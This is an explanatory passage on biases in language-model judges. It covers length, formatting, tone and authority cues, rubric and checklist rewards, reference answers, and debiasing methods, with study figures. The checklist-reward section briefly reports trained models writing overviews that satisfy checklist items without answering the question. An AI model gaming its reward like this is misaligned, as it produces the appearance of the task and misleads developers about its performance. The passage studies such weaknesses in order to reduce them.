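With equal weights, the formatted answer would win by 4.0 to 3.3. The fixed weights prevent this because going from the lowest to the highest style score adds only 0.4 points to the total, less than one point of correctness adds. But in the last row, the formatting has also raised the other two scores. The formatted answer, though flawed, now matches or beats the plain one on every criterion, so no choice of weights can put the plain answer ahead. A rubric therefore helps only if the judge can score each criterion independently.

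### Rating accuracy on its own

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this with planted errors. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length (about 100 or 50 words), the factual errors and the quality of the English. Wu and Aji corrected the versions by hand, and judges then compared every pair in both orders. The researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which work like Bradley–Terry scores: a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

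The table converts GPT-4's ratings into the expected share of wins for a long answer against a short, correct one.

| Long answer | One overall verdict | Accuracy, scored in one call with other criteria | Accuracy, scored in its own call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 69% | 56% |
| One minor factual error | 86% | 61% | 45% |
| Several minor factual errors | 65% | 37% | 28% |

Two correct answers should tie on accuracy, and they nearly do when the judge scores accuracy in a separate call. When it scores accuracy and the other criteria in one call, length still has a clear influence, and the long answer with one error beats the short answer with none. Wu and Aji suspect that criteria scored together affect each other, even if the judge is prompted to assess them independently.

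The drop from 90% to 56% doesn't measure the share of bias removed, because the columns are based on different questions. The prompt for the overall verdict asked about the level of detail, which is a reason to prefer the longer answer. When accuracy was scored in a separate call, the preference for length still appeared in the helpfulness ratings, where the long answer with several errors would beat the short correct one 80% of the time. The two answers were rated equally on language.

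Recombining the three ratings can therefore undo the correction. A simple average gives the flawed answer 1147 points and the correct one 1122. If helpfulness and language split the remaining weight equally, the correct answer wins only when accuracy gets more than 42% of the total. Wu and Aji advise against combining the dimensions, since it is unclear which should take priority. A leaderboard can publish the three ratings separately, but most training methods require one reward or one winner, so the developer has to choose the weights.

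The evidence comes from a single judge, GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and from a small set of artificial errors, but the errors are at least known. Twenty human experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons and rated long answers with several errors about as highly as short correct ones, both overall and on accuracy. Matching their ratings would have made GPT-4 less accurate here, so they would be a poor target for this correction.

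### How judges weigh the criteria

Most rubrics that score all criteria in one call let the judge decide how to weight them. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied the effect of this on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. They rewrote the prompt so that the judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict, and they instructed it not to mix the criteria or favour longer answers. The correlations between a model's overall score and its score on each criterion, averaged over four judges, were as follows.

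| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations don't prove that style determines the verdict, since a better model may well write answers that are more correct, more complete and better styled. In a further analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one common factor. It is harder to explain in this way why conciseness had almost no relation to the outcome, even though the prompt listed it as one of five criteria.

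The team also introduced faults into the answers of the top-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Repetitive wording lowered it by 8%, compression by 63%, and a sarcastic tone by 96%. The faults aren't equally severe, since one false statement leaves the rest of a long answer intact, while sarcasm affects all of it and compression may remove useful explanation. Even so, a judge that gave priority to correctness probably wouldn't penalise tone seven times as heavily as a false statement. In a separate test, adding references to the answers cut the score by about half, and the judge often described them as unnecessary, so evidently not every judge rewards citations.

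A follow-up by Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely individual verdicts follow the criterion scores. The researchers fitted a regression of the overall verdict $o_i$ on the five scores $f_{ij}$,

$$o_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij}+\epsilon_i$$

and a second version that also allowed for squares and interactions. The share of variance that the better fit leaves unexplained indicates how far the judge departs from any fixed rule for combining its own scores. It was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 71% with reasoning and between 87% and 91% without.

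The highest figures probably overstate the problem. The prompt let the judge choose new weights for each question, so some departure from a fixed rule was to be expected. DeepSeek-R1-32B also failed to produce readable scores in 13% to 17% of its judgments in two of the main settings, and the scoring procedure recorded these as "no preference". The inconsistency is not visible on a leaderboard, because the criteria explained more than 99% of the variance between models after the benchmark's usual conversion to Elo-style ratings.

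An operator can eliminate the unexplained variance by replacing the judge's overall verdict with a weighted sum of the criterion scores. But *When Judgment Becomes Noise* also found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. If all the scores rise and fall together, any reasonable set of weights gives much the same ranking. The scores could be correlated because formatting raises all of them, as in the last row of the example, or because good answers tend to be good in every respect. Cue-perturbed pairs could distinguish the two explanations, because the correctness score should stay the same if only the formatting changes.

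Scoring the criteria in separate calls changed the raw scores considerably in this study but largely preserved the ranking of the models. Wu and Aji saw the ranking reverse because they had deliberately compared accurate answers with longer, less accurate ones. On a leaderboard where longer answers also tend to be more accurate, there is less bias to correct, so the extra calls bring little benefit.

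### Rubrics and checklists as training rewards

Developers can also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, particularly for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes prompting a language model to write a separate rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer. Each item has a weight and belongs to one of four categories. "Essential" items cover critical facts and safety checks, "important" items cover reasoning and completeness, "optional" items cover style and extra depth, and "pitfall" items name common mistakes. The rubric, rather than the judge, determines how much style counts, and it is written before the judge scores the answer.

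The prompt defines an essential item as one whose omission invalidates the response, but a weighted sum doesn't enforce that. If one essential item carries 30% of the weight, an answer that misses it can still score 0.7 and beat an answer that satisfies it but misses several lesser items. To make the item essential, the developer needs an additional rule, such as setting the whole reward to zero when an answer misses it.

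Checklists split quality into even narrower criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) requires each item to be objective, so that it is easy to verify, and atomic, covering only one aspect of quality. One reason for these requirements is earlier evidence that rewarding a bad answer often does more harm in reinforcement learning than failing to reward a good one. Checklists that a model wrote from the instruction alone read more naturally, but those it wrote using candidate answers as well were more objective, more atomic and better overall, according to a blind assessment by GPT-4o.

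Precise items don't prevent a model from exploiting the reward. In early experiments, models trained to complete checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. An overview can mention every required point without giving the answer, so a judge may well mark most items as met. The checklist creates this new cue, which, unlike length or markdown, would not appear in a standard test for bias.

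Later research has extended rubric rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes one project in which automatic checks for problems with definite answers, combined with rubrics for open-ended questions, outperformed either reward alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics guided by subject experts.

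A gain in performance is evidence that the reward identifies good answers better than the alternative, but it does not show that bias has fallen. A rubric could improve error detection without reducing the preference for long answers, which would make the trained model both more accurate and more verbose. Something similar happened with Soumik's combined correction, which included a one-call rubric. To measure the effect on bias, developers would have to score the same cue-perturbed pairs with both the rubric reward and the reward it replaces.

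### Cues that come from the rubric

Some rubrics explicitly reward a cue. Both papers by Feuer and colleagues used a prompt with the sentence "Short answers typically score higher on correctness". Wu and Aji defined helpfulness partly by the depth of the response, so a preference for longer answers on that criterion partly reflected the rubric. An operator who wants to remove a cue's influence should first check that the rubric doesn't reward it.

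The layout of the scale can also affect scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found that adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt in a test of a financial assistant shifted the scores of unrelated answers. They then had five judges grade single answers from 1 to 5 on four datasets, using a description of what each score means. Listing the descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed GPT-4o's score on 20% to 24% of the answers, depending on the dataset. A random order changed 19% to 28%. Replacing the numerals with letter grades or Roman numerals changed 16% to 23%, and supplying a reference answer also changed many scores.

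Most changes were small. When reversing the order changed GPT-4o's score on the largest dataset, the score moved by 1.2 points on average. Smaller judges were generally less stable, with Qwen3 8B changing up to 46% of its scores. These rates count changes in either direction, so they measure instability rather than bias. If a change of layout raises all scores equally, rankings stay the same, but the shift matters more when someone compares scores from different prompts or accepts only training examples above a fixed score.

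*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges favor earlier or later positions in a list of score descriptions. It treats the list as a multiple-choice question and rotates it so that each description appears in every position. A judge with no position preference would then choose each of the five positions 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. gpt-oss-20b chose the last 17% of the time and the first 28%, while gpt-oss-120b showed almost no preference. With scores listed in the usual ascending order, Gemma would therefore tend to give high scores and gpt-oss-20b low ones.

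Averaging the scores over all the rotations cancels this preference, much as swapping does for two answers. To test whether this also improves the scores, the team compared the average of ten rotations with the average of ten runs of the fixed order, for six judges on two datasets with human ratings. Correlation with the human ratings rose detectably in 8 of the 12 cases, mostly for the judges with the strongest position preference, and the largest gain was 0.083. Some of the gain may come from averaging varied scores rather than from debiasing, because the ten fixed-order runs used temperature 0 by default and so would barely vary. Random orders worked about as well as exact rotation. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%.

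Xu and colleagues also repeated the test with scales of two, three, five and nine points. For five of the six judges, position bias was weakest with three or five options and strongest with two or nine. A yes/no checklist has two options per item, so it may have the same problem, although the experiment used descriptions of quality rather than factual questions. Alternating the order of "yes" and "no" would be a simple precaution.

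When one prompt covers several criteria, their order also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found that changing the order of the rubric alone changed which candidate answer came top on 15% to 41% of prompts. On a five-point scale, several candidates will often have similar scores, so even a small shift can change the winner. Scoring each criterion in its own call avoids this effect. If one call covers all the criteria, the operator can shuffle them instead. In training, this need not take extra calls, because using a new random order for each judgment turns a systematic preference into noise that partly averages out over many examples.

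The level of detail in the instructions and the choice of rating scale can also change the results. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges. When the models classified 600 answers as right or wrong, detailed prompts reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, although design choices rarely affected accuracy. When they rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing only the rating scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. A before-and-after test of a rubric should therefore keep the scale and the amount of instruction constant. Otherwise the measured change may come from the new format rather than from dividing the verdict into criteria.

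## Giving the judge a reference answer

A rubric can include factual accuracy as a criterion, but a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge may rely on length, layout or a confident tone instead. A reference answer is a trusted answer that the judge compares with the candidates.

The operator gets the reference from an expert or from a language model, which may be the judge itself, given only the question. The judge's prompt then contains the question, the reference, the candidate answers and an instruction to treat the reference as the standard. The same reference works for every comparison on a question, so the time and money required depend mostly on who writes it. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), each finance question and its expert answer took about an hour. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026),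 60,000 references from the model DeepSeek-V3 cost about 40 dollars.

One question in MT-Bench asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Without a reference, the judge has to work out the area before it can grade the answers. If the prompt gives the answer as 3, the judge only has to check whether each candidate arrives at 3, and a well-presented derivation of some other number should lose. The reference is less useful when both candidates arrive at 3, because the judge must then choose on other grounds and presentation can influence it as before.

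### The first test, on ten mathematics questions

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* made the technique widely known. In its test, GPT-4 judged two small models' answers to ten math questions in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of the 20 judgments with the ordinary prompt, 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and 3 when it received as a reference its own solution from a separate call.

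GPT-4 could have produced everything in the reference itself. In one example, it solved an elementary problem correctly when asked separately but misjudged the candidate answers. When it solved problems while it could see the candidate answers, it often repeated their mistakes. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the judge solve the problem without seeing them. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, loses this benefit because its prompt instructs the judge to write its own answer first but already includes both candidate answers.

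With only ten questions, the difference between 3 failures and 6 could be due to chance. The count also excludes the opposite error, where the judge rejects a correct answer, and a reference can make that error more common.

### Who writes the reference

A reference answer that the judge writes itself can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. Krumdick and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and added 160 on business and finance. Six models answered all 200, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, and the judge saw both orders.

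The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and the analysts on these pairs, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly as a candidate and questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
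| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

A judge's own reference answer helped a good deal on questions the judge could answer, but on questions it couldn't, the reference lowered agreement with the analysts for all five judges. Each drop is within the margin of error, though all five are in the same direction. GPT-4o's overall kappa doesn't show this drop, because it rose from 0.47 to 0.64 with the judge's own references. The harm didn't appear when judges graded answers one at a time, where four of the five agreed slightly more often with the analysts on the questions they had got wrong.

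Human references raised agreement most on questions the judge could not answer correctly itself. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the analysts saw the same references when they marked the answers. Krumdick and colleagues also conclude that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with its own. This holds for single answers, where Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached 0.63 and GPT-4o with its own reached 0.52, but not for pairs, where Qwen reached 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.64.

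A human reference helps mainly because it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, using its verified answers as references gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human references, and the difference was not statistically significant. People can therefore check a model's references instead of writing new ones. Skipping the check is risky, since 15 of the 40 MT-Bench references, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or inconsistent, including the one for the triangle, which gave its area as 0.

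### When the reference is wrong

A wrong reference can be worse than no reference. Krumdick and colleagues edited their human references to give a wrong final answer in the same style. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.21 with these references and 0.46 with none. With references from unrelated questions, it was 0.50. The judges could evidently disregard an irrelevant reference, but a plausible error led them to reject correct answers. Occasionally a judge detected the error and did not follow the reference.

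Judges overrule the reference much more often when it contradicts a well-known fact. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in four question sets with false ones and told 13 judges to grade by the supplied reference. Each question had two candidates, one matching the original answer and one matching the replacement. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random replacements cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that relied only on its own knowledge would score near zero, because it would accept the original answer and reject the replacement. Rejecting both candidates would give a score of 50%, and most of the lost accuracy did come from rejecting candidates that matched the replacement.

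The drop was usually smaller when the replacement was plausible, and it almost disappeared when the replacement matched the answer the judge itself would have given. Step-by-step reasoning prompts, worked examples and more detailed instructions helped little. Lee, Hwang and colleagues consider this a basic limitation of current judges, since larger models were not consistently better. But the reasoning models they tested did far better. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same test, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version dropped to 49.3%.

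It is unclear whether a judge should always follow the reference answer. Overruling it protects the result when the reference is wrong, but brings back an outdated answer when the facts have changed since the judge's training. Telling the judge to rely on the reference more or less can't fix both problems, so checking the references is still necessary.

### Correct answers that don't match

A correct reference answer can still mislead a judge, because it is usually only one way to answer the question. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an AI judge with human raters on legal questions that have official answers. The two agreed on 88.3% of cases, but the judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the answers the judge rejected were consistent with the official one but less specific.

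Different judges can also make opposite errors when given the same reference. In a check of 100 mathematics gradings per judge, *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) found that GPT-4o had a 10% rate of rejecting correct answers and never accepted a wrong one, while Gemma 2 27B never rejected a correct answer but had a 15% rate of accepting wrong ones. All the errors concerned units. The reference settled the number, but the judges differed in how strictly they required the unit to match.

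Giving the judge a reference answer to reduce bias can introduce a new bias, because the judge may prefer the candidate that resembles the reference in wording, length or layout when another is just as good. Some prompts explicitly ask for this resemblance. Shi and colleagues tested one called RefMatch, which tells the judge to act as a "semantic and stylistic matcher". Their main prompt, RefEval, discourages content that goes beyond the reference, so a short reference makes a long answer look worse. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a study of questions about legal documents, uses a prompt that warns the judge that the reference may be terse and that extra detail is not in itself a fault. With the same reference, these two prompts could push the judge's length preference in opposite directions. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses a prompt that asks only for consistency with the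 reference and tells the judge to ignore style, length and tone.

Resemblance to the reference is a poor predictor of correctness, at least on hard questions. Krumdick and colleagues tested programs that pick the candidate most similar to the reference. The best program reached a kappa of 0.38, while the weakest judge given a human reference reached 0.50. Judges therefore do more than match texts, though resemblance may still influence them.

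*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, includes controls that could reveal such a pull. Besides the essays, the judges grade the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that merely repeats the facts. The solution to the different case has the style and structure of a model answer but the wrong content, so a high score for it would mean that the judge rewards answers for looking like a reference.

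### When there is no single right answer

Essays, summaries and advice have many good answers, so the reference can only be an example. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) pairs the instructor's solution to a business case with a rubric. The prompt includes a reminder that some questions have no objectively correct answer, and the judge awards points by the rubric's criteria, using the solution as an illustration. Developers can also derive the criteria from a reference, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

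Shi and colleagues ran the broadest test of using a model's answer as the reference. They took five sets of answer pairs labeled with human preferences and had GPT-4o write references for most of the sets. 11 weaker models judged each pair in both orders. The table shows the judges' average accuracy (how often they agreed with the human choice) over all five sets and on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially attractive.

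| Prompt | All five sets | LLMBar adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no reference | 72.3% | 61.7% |
| Basic, with reference | 74.0% | 66.3% |
| Detailed, no reference | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| Detailed, with reference (RefEval) | 79.1% | 74.9% |
| Match the reference (RefMatch) | 77.7% | 74.1% |

RefEval's 6.8-point gain is measured against the basic prompt, so it includes the effect of better instructions. The gain between the two detailed prompts is 5.4 points, and adding a reference to the basic prompt gives a gain of 1.7 points. Weak judges gained most, while Llama 3.1 70B, already at 85.6% with the detailed prompt, rose by only 0.3 points. The judges also agreed with one another more often, 81.4% of the time compared with 76.6%. The reference could have increased agreement by making the judges more accurate or by giving them a shared bias towards GPT-4o's way of answering.

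Many LLMBar pairs have an objectively better answer, so not all of these pairs are open-ended. When Shi and colleagues used reference-guided verdicts to train two models, both improved substantially on coding and mathematics, but one gained less on creative tasks.

A reference summary may be the wrong thing to show a judge that is evaluating summaries. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested judges on finding errors in news summaries. Showing the original article made the judges' complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Judges shown only the reference did no better than judges shown neither text, with a balanced accuracy of 0.552 against 0.565, where 0.5 is chance. A good summary can include facts that the reference omits, and a judge that treats the reference as complete will probably mistake them for errors.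 A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

The source document is a better standard for this kind of task because it supports every faithful summary. On LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of statements to be checked against source texts, giving three judges the source raised their balanced accuracy from between 0.565 and 0.587 to between 0.775 and 0.795. The judges' prices differed by a factor of at least ten, yet the cheapest judge with the source did better than the best judge without it. But the source only helps judges check whether a summary is faithful, so surface cues still affect their decisions about which of two faithful summaries reads better.

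### Better accuracy, or less bias?

Nearly all of this evidence is about accuracy, and a reference can raise accuracy without reducing bias. Suppose a correct answer leads a wrong one by 0.5 log-odds on content, but the wrong one gets a bonus of 0.8 for neat formatting. The judge picks the correct answer with probability $\sigma(0.5-0.8)=0.43$. A reference that makes the error obvious might raise the content lead to 2, which would raise this probability by 34 points, to $\sigma(2-0.8)=0.77$. But if two answers are equally good, the formatted one wins with probability $\sigma(0.8)=0.69$ with or without the reference, so the bias score on equal pairs stays at 0.38.

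The gain of about 7 points on the adversarial LLMBar pairs is equally consistent with this account and with a real reduction in the layout bonus. The MT-Bench failures are grading errors. Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured whether judges follow the reference, and Kumar and colleagues measured how well judges find errors.

Krumdick and colleagues did measure one bias directly, self-preference. They compared how often judges accepted their own wrong answers and those of other models. The judges were more lenient towards their own answers with every type of reference. The gap was especially large without a reference or with one the judge had written, and a human reference narrowed it. As in Mahbub and Feng's tests, part of this leniency probably comes from the judge mistaking its wrong answers for right ones, an error that a correct reference removes. The comparison covers only wrong answers,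 so it can't show how much favouritism would remain when both answers are right.

For length and formatting, an operator could run the judge on the same cue-perturbed pairs with no reference, a plain reference and a formatted reference. If having a reference weakens the cue, the bias score should move towards its target with both references. If the judge is matching styles, it will prefer answers laid out like the reference.

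## Telling the judge to ignore a cue, or removing the cue first

A reference answer tells the judge more about the content but leaves the cue in place. An operator who knows which cue is biasing the judge can target it directly. The simplest way is to warn the judge about the cue in the prompt. The judge can also check whether the cue influenced its verdict, or a separate model trained to detect bias can check instead. A language model can also rewrite both answers in a neutral form before the judge compares them.

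A warning adds only a few lines to the prompt, while the other methods need at least one more call. But cues are often correlated with quality. Citations, for example, can be decoration or evidence, and a judge that ignores them may ignore the evidence too.

### Three methods on seven cues

Yin and colleagues compared warnings, self-criticism and a trained detector on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, with 500 samples for each of seven cues. The detector and four of the test sets came from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025). The length set pairs a bare correct number with a long, wrong solution to a mathematics problem. Another set adds a made-up note claiming that 90% of people prefer the worse answer. In the tone set, the correct option sounds gloomy and the wrong ones cheerful, and the fourth set tests the effect of answer order.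 For the other three cues, Yin and colleagues used a language model to rewrite wrong answers so that they cited invented studies, sounded certain or looked like a textbook solution, and to make the correct answers casual, hesitant or unformatted.

Each warning names the cue and states that it is not evidence of quality. The authority warning, for instance, tells the judge that fake citations don't make an answer more correct and that it should not penalise an answer for lacking them. The standard prompt already told the judge to be objective and avoid bias, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of naming a particular cue.

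In self-criticism, the judge first gives a verdict as usual. In a second call, it receives the question, the answers, its verdict and a definition of the bias. It reasons about whether the bias affected the verdict and ends with yes or no. In a third call, it decides again with this analysis in the prompt. The detector, called RBD (Reasoning-based Bias Detector), replaces the judge in the second call.

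The table gives the average accuracy of the three judges, except for order, where it gives order consistency.

| Cue | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-criticism | Detector (RBD-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 92.5% |
| Confident wording | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 94.0% |
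| Majority opinion | 91.3% | 93.9% | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| Cheerful tone | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Order (consistency) | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 72.9% |

Warnings helped most against fabricated authority, raising Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. They did not help with length or formatting. The formatting warning lowered accuracy in all three judges, but only by two to four verdicts out of 500, which is probably noise. Claude's order consistency was 91.2%, 91.8% and 92.6% in three experiments with nominally the same self-criticism prompt, so differences of about a point mean little.

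Self-criticism improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and cue, and the exception was gpt-oss-120b's order consistency. The largest gain was 15 points, for Gemma on length.

These gains don't show what share of the bias was removed, because Yin and colleagues do not report the judges' accuracy on the same questions without the added cues. Some of Claude's remaining errors on the authority set may come from false beliefs rather than the citations.

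The tests also can't detect overcorrection, because all of them except the order set attach the cue only to the wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 in log-odds on content, and the wrong one gets a bonus of 0.8 for its citations. The judge then picks the correct answer with probability $\sigma(1-0.8)=0.55$. Removing the bonus raises this to $\sigma(1)=0.73$, but turning it into an equally large penalty raises it to $\sigma(1+0.8)=0.86$. A judge that overcorrects therefore scores better than one that ignores the cue. Detecting overcorrection would require pairs in which the correct answer has the cue.

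High accuracy on such pairs doesn't rule out a strong preference between equally good answers either. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 97.6% of the formatting pairs with the standard prompt, but it could still have a formatting bias as large as the one Soumik measured in an older Claude model, because a wrong number in a mathematics problem can outweigh a bias of that size.

### Biased verdicts that self-criticism misses

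Self-criticism did worse than a warning for all three judges on the fabricated-authority set. Claude made 106 errors there with the standard prompt. The warning fixed 62 of them and, judging by the final accuracy, caused three new ones. Self-criticism fixed only 28 but caused no new ones.

Yin and colleagues traced the difference to the critic's yes-or-no decision. In one example, the question was which link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The correct answer, worded hesitantly, was that there is no link between the vaccine and autism. Claude chose the wrong answer, which was that Wakefield documented such a link. In its critique, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent, but it concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the chosen answer addressed the question more directly, so the verdict stood.

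The critic has to determine why the judge chose an answer, which is harder than determining whether the answer is right. Its prompt also tells it to report bias only on clear, specific evidence and to answer no in ambiguous cases. These instructions may explain why it made few corrections and introduced no new errors. A warning avoids the need to work out the judge's reasons because the judge reads it before forming a verdict.

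The critic doesn't need to be told exactly which cue is present. When Claude was given definitions of all seven biases but not told which applied, its accuracy was 84.4% on authority, the same as with the specific definition, and 97.8% on length, compared with 98.6%. A critic asked only about "any systematic bias" did worse on both cues, and its 94.8% on length was barely above the standard prompt's 94.0%. An operator who doesn't know which cue matters should therefore list the likely ones.

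### What the trained detector does

To train the detector, Yang and colleagues had judges grade each pair with and without the cue. They labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it. A reasoning model then wrote an analysis of each verdict, and they kept only the analyses that reached the correct label. They trained detectors of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 1,670 of these examples. The trained detector reads the answers, the verdict and the judge's name. If it finds bias, the judge reads its analysis and decides again, and the cycle can repeat.

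Yang and colleagues do report accuracy without the cue, so we can estimate how much of the lost accuracy the detector restored. The table averages their eight judges, which range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Cue | Accuracy without the cue | With the cue | With the cue and RBD-8B | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 84.3% | 54.4% | 91.6% | 125% |
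| Majority opinion | 66.1% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 87% |
| Cheerful tone | 89.8% | 77.5% | 86.0% | 69% |

Bias removal alone can't explain a share of 125%. Llama 3.1 8B is the extreme case, with an accuracy of 47.4% without the cue, 20.2% with it and 92.0% after the detector's advice. Either the detector helped the judge find the right answer, or it pushed the judge towards short answers, which were always correct in this set. The length test also didn't measure the effect of length alone, because Yang and colleagues shortened the correct answer by cutting its reasoning, from a worked solution of about 100 tokens to a final number of about two tokens.

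The detector appears to work partly as a second judge. Its analysis compares the two answers on their merits before concluding whether the verdict was biased. GPT-4o's accuracy on the length set rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it received only the detector's yes or no, and to 91.2% when it received the full analysis.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the detector had just learned to favour short answers, using a test set in which the longer answer was always correct. A version of the detector trained only on yes-or-no labels got every case wrong, while the version trained on analyses remained accurate. This makes it less likely that the second version relies on a crude preference for short answers, but the check covered the detector's labels, not the judge's final verdicts.

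A warning removed far less bias in their tests. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to avoid the bias raised its accuracy on the length set from 56.2% to 57.6%, recovering about 4% of the accuracy lost to the cue. On tone, the warning lowered accuracy slightly. Warnings were ineffective against length bias in both studies, although the judges are about two years apart.

The detector transfers unevenly to other judges and cues. In Yin and colleagues' tests, it still helped with length and also with fabricated authority, which was not in its training. But across the three new cues, it lowered accuracy in 5 of 9 cases, all of them on confidence or formatting. It also lowered order consistency in all three judges, from 83.7% to 60.4% for Gemma. With Yang and colleagues' older judges, it had raised consistency by 7 points on average. The drop may be because the detector checks each order separately. If it flags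 the verdict in only one order, a previously consistent judge may change just one of its two verdicts.

The 8B detector takes about 6.6 seconds and costs about a quarter of a cent per verdict. Self-criticism by a large judge probably costs more, but it needs no training data and gave better results on all three new cues.

### Describing the style to the judge

A trained helper can also act before the judge gives its verdict. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score research ideas. To build their benchmark, SciStyleBench, they took 600 ideas from machine learning papers and had a language model write versions that kept the substance but changed the style, for example to sound wordy, overconfident or visionary. Other versions changed the substance by removing supporting detail, adding a flaw or adding useful information.

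Its style index measures how far a change of style moves the score. As defined, it reduces to the average absolute difference between the scores of a restyled version and a neutral paraphrase of the same idea:

$$\text{SBI}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|J(\text{restyled})-J(\text{paraphrase})\big|$$

The index has no sign, so it rises whether a judge rewards or penalises a style. Two further measures cover resolution by tracking how often the judge gives the stronger of two ideas the higher score, and how often a strong idea in plain words outscores a weak one presented persuasively.

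The correction is a note, given to the judge with each idea, that describes the style, how far it departs from neutral writing and what the judge should disregard. Ji and colleagues trained a small model to write these notes so that the judge's scores would match those it gives with an ideal note. They compared the trained model's notes with notes from an untrained large model, and with a prompt that asks the judge to consider the influence of style before scoring. The table shows averages across four general-purpose judges and three settings with different background literature.

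| Method | Style index | Stronger idea scores higher | Strong plain idea beats weak embellished one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.566 | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| Prompt to consider style | 0.581 | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Notes from an untrained model | 0.999 | 56.0% | 85.3% |
| Notes from the trained model | 0.501 | 75.9% | 89.9% |

The untrained notes probably caused overcorrection. Persuasive presentation now rarely helped a weak idea win, but the scores of sound ideas became much more dependent on style. The smallest judge, Qwen3.5 4B, chose the strong, plainly presented idea every time, but its ability to recognise the stronger idea fell from 80% to about 50%.

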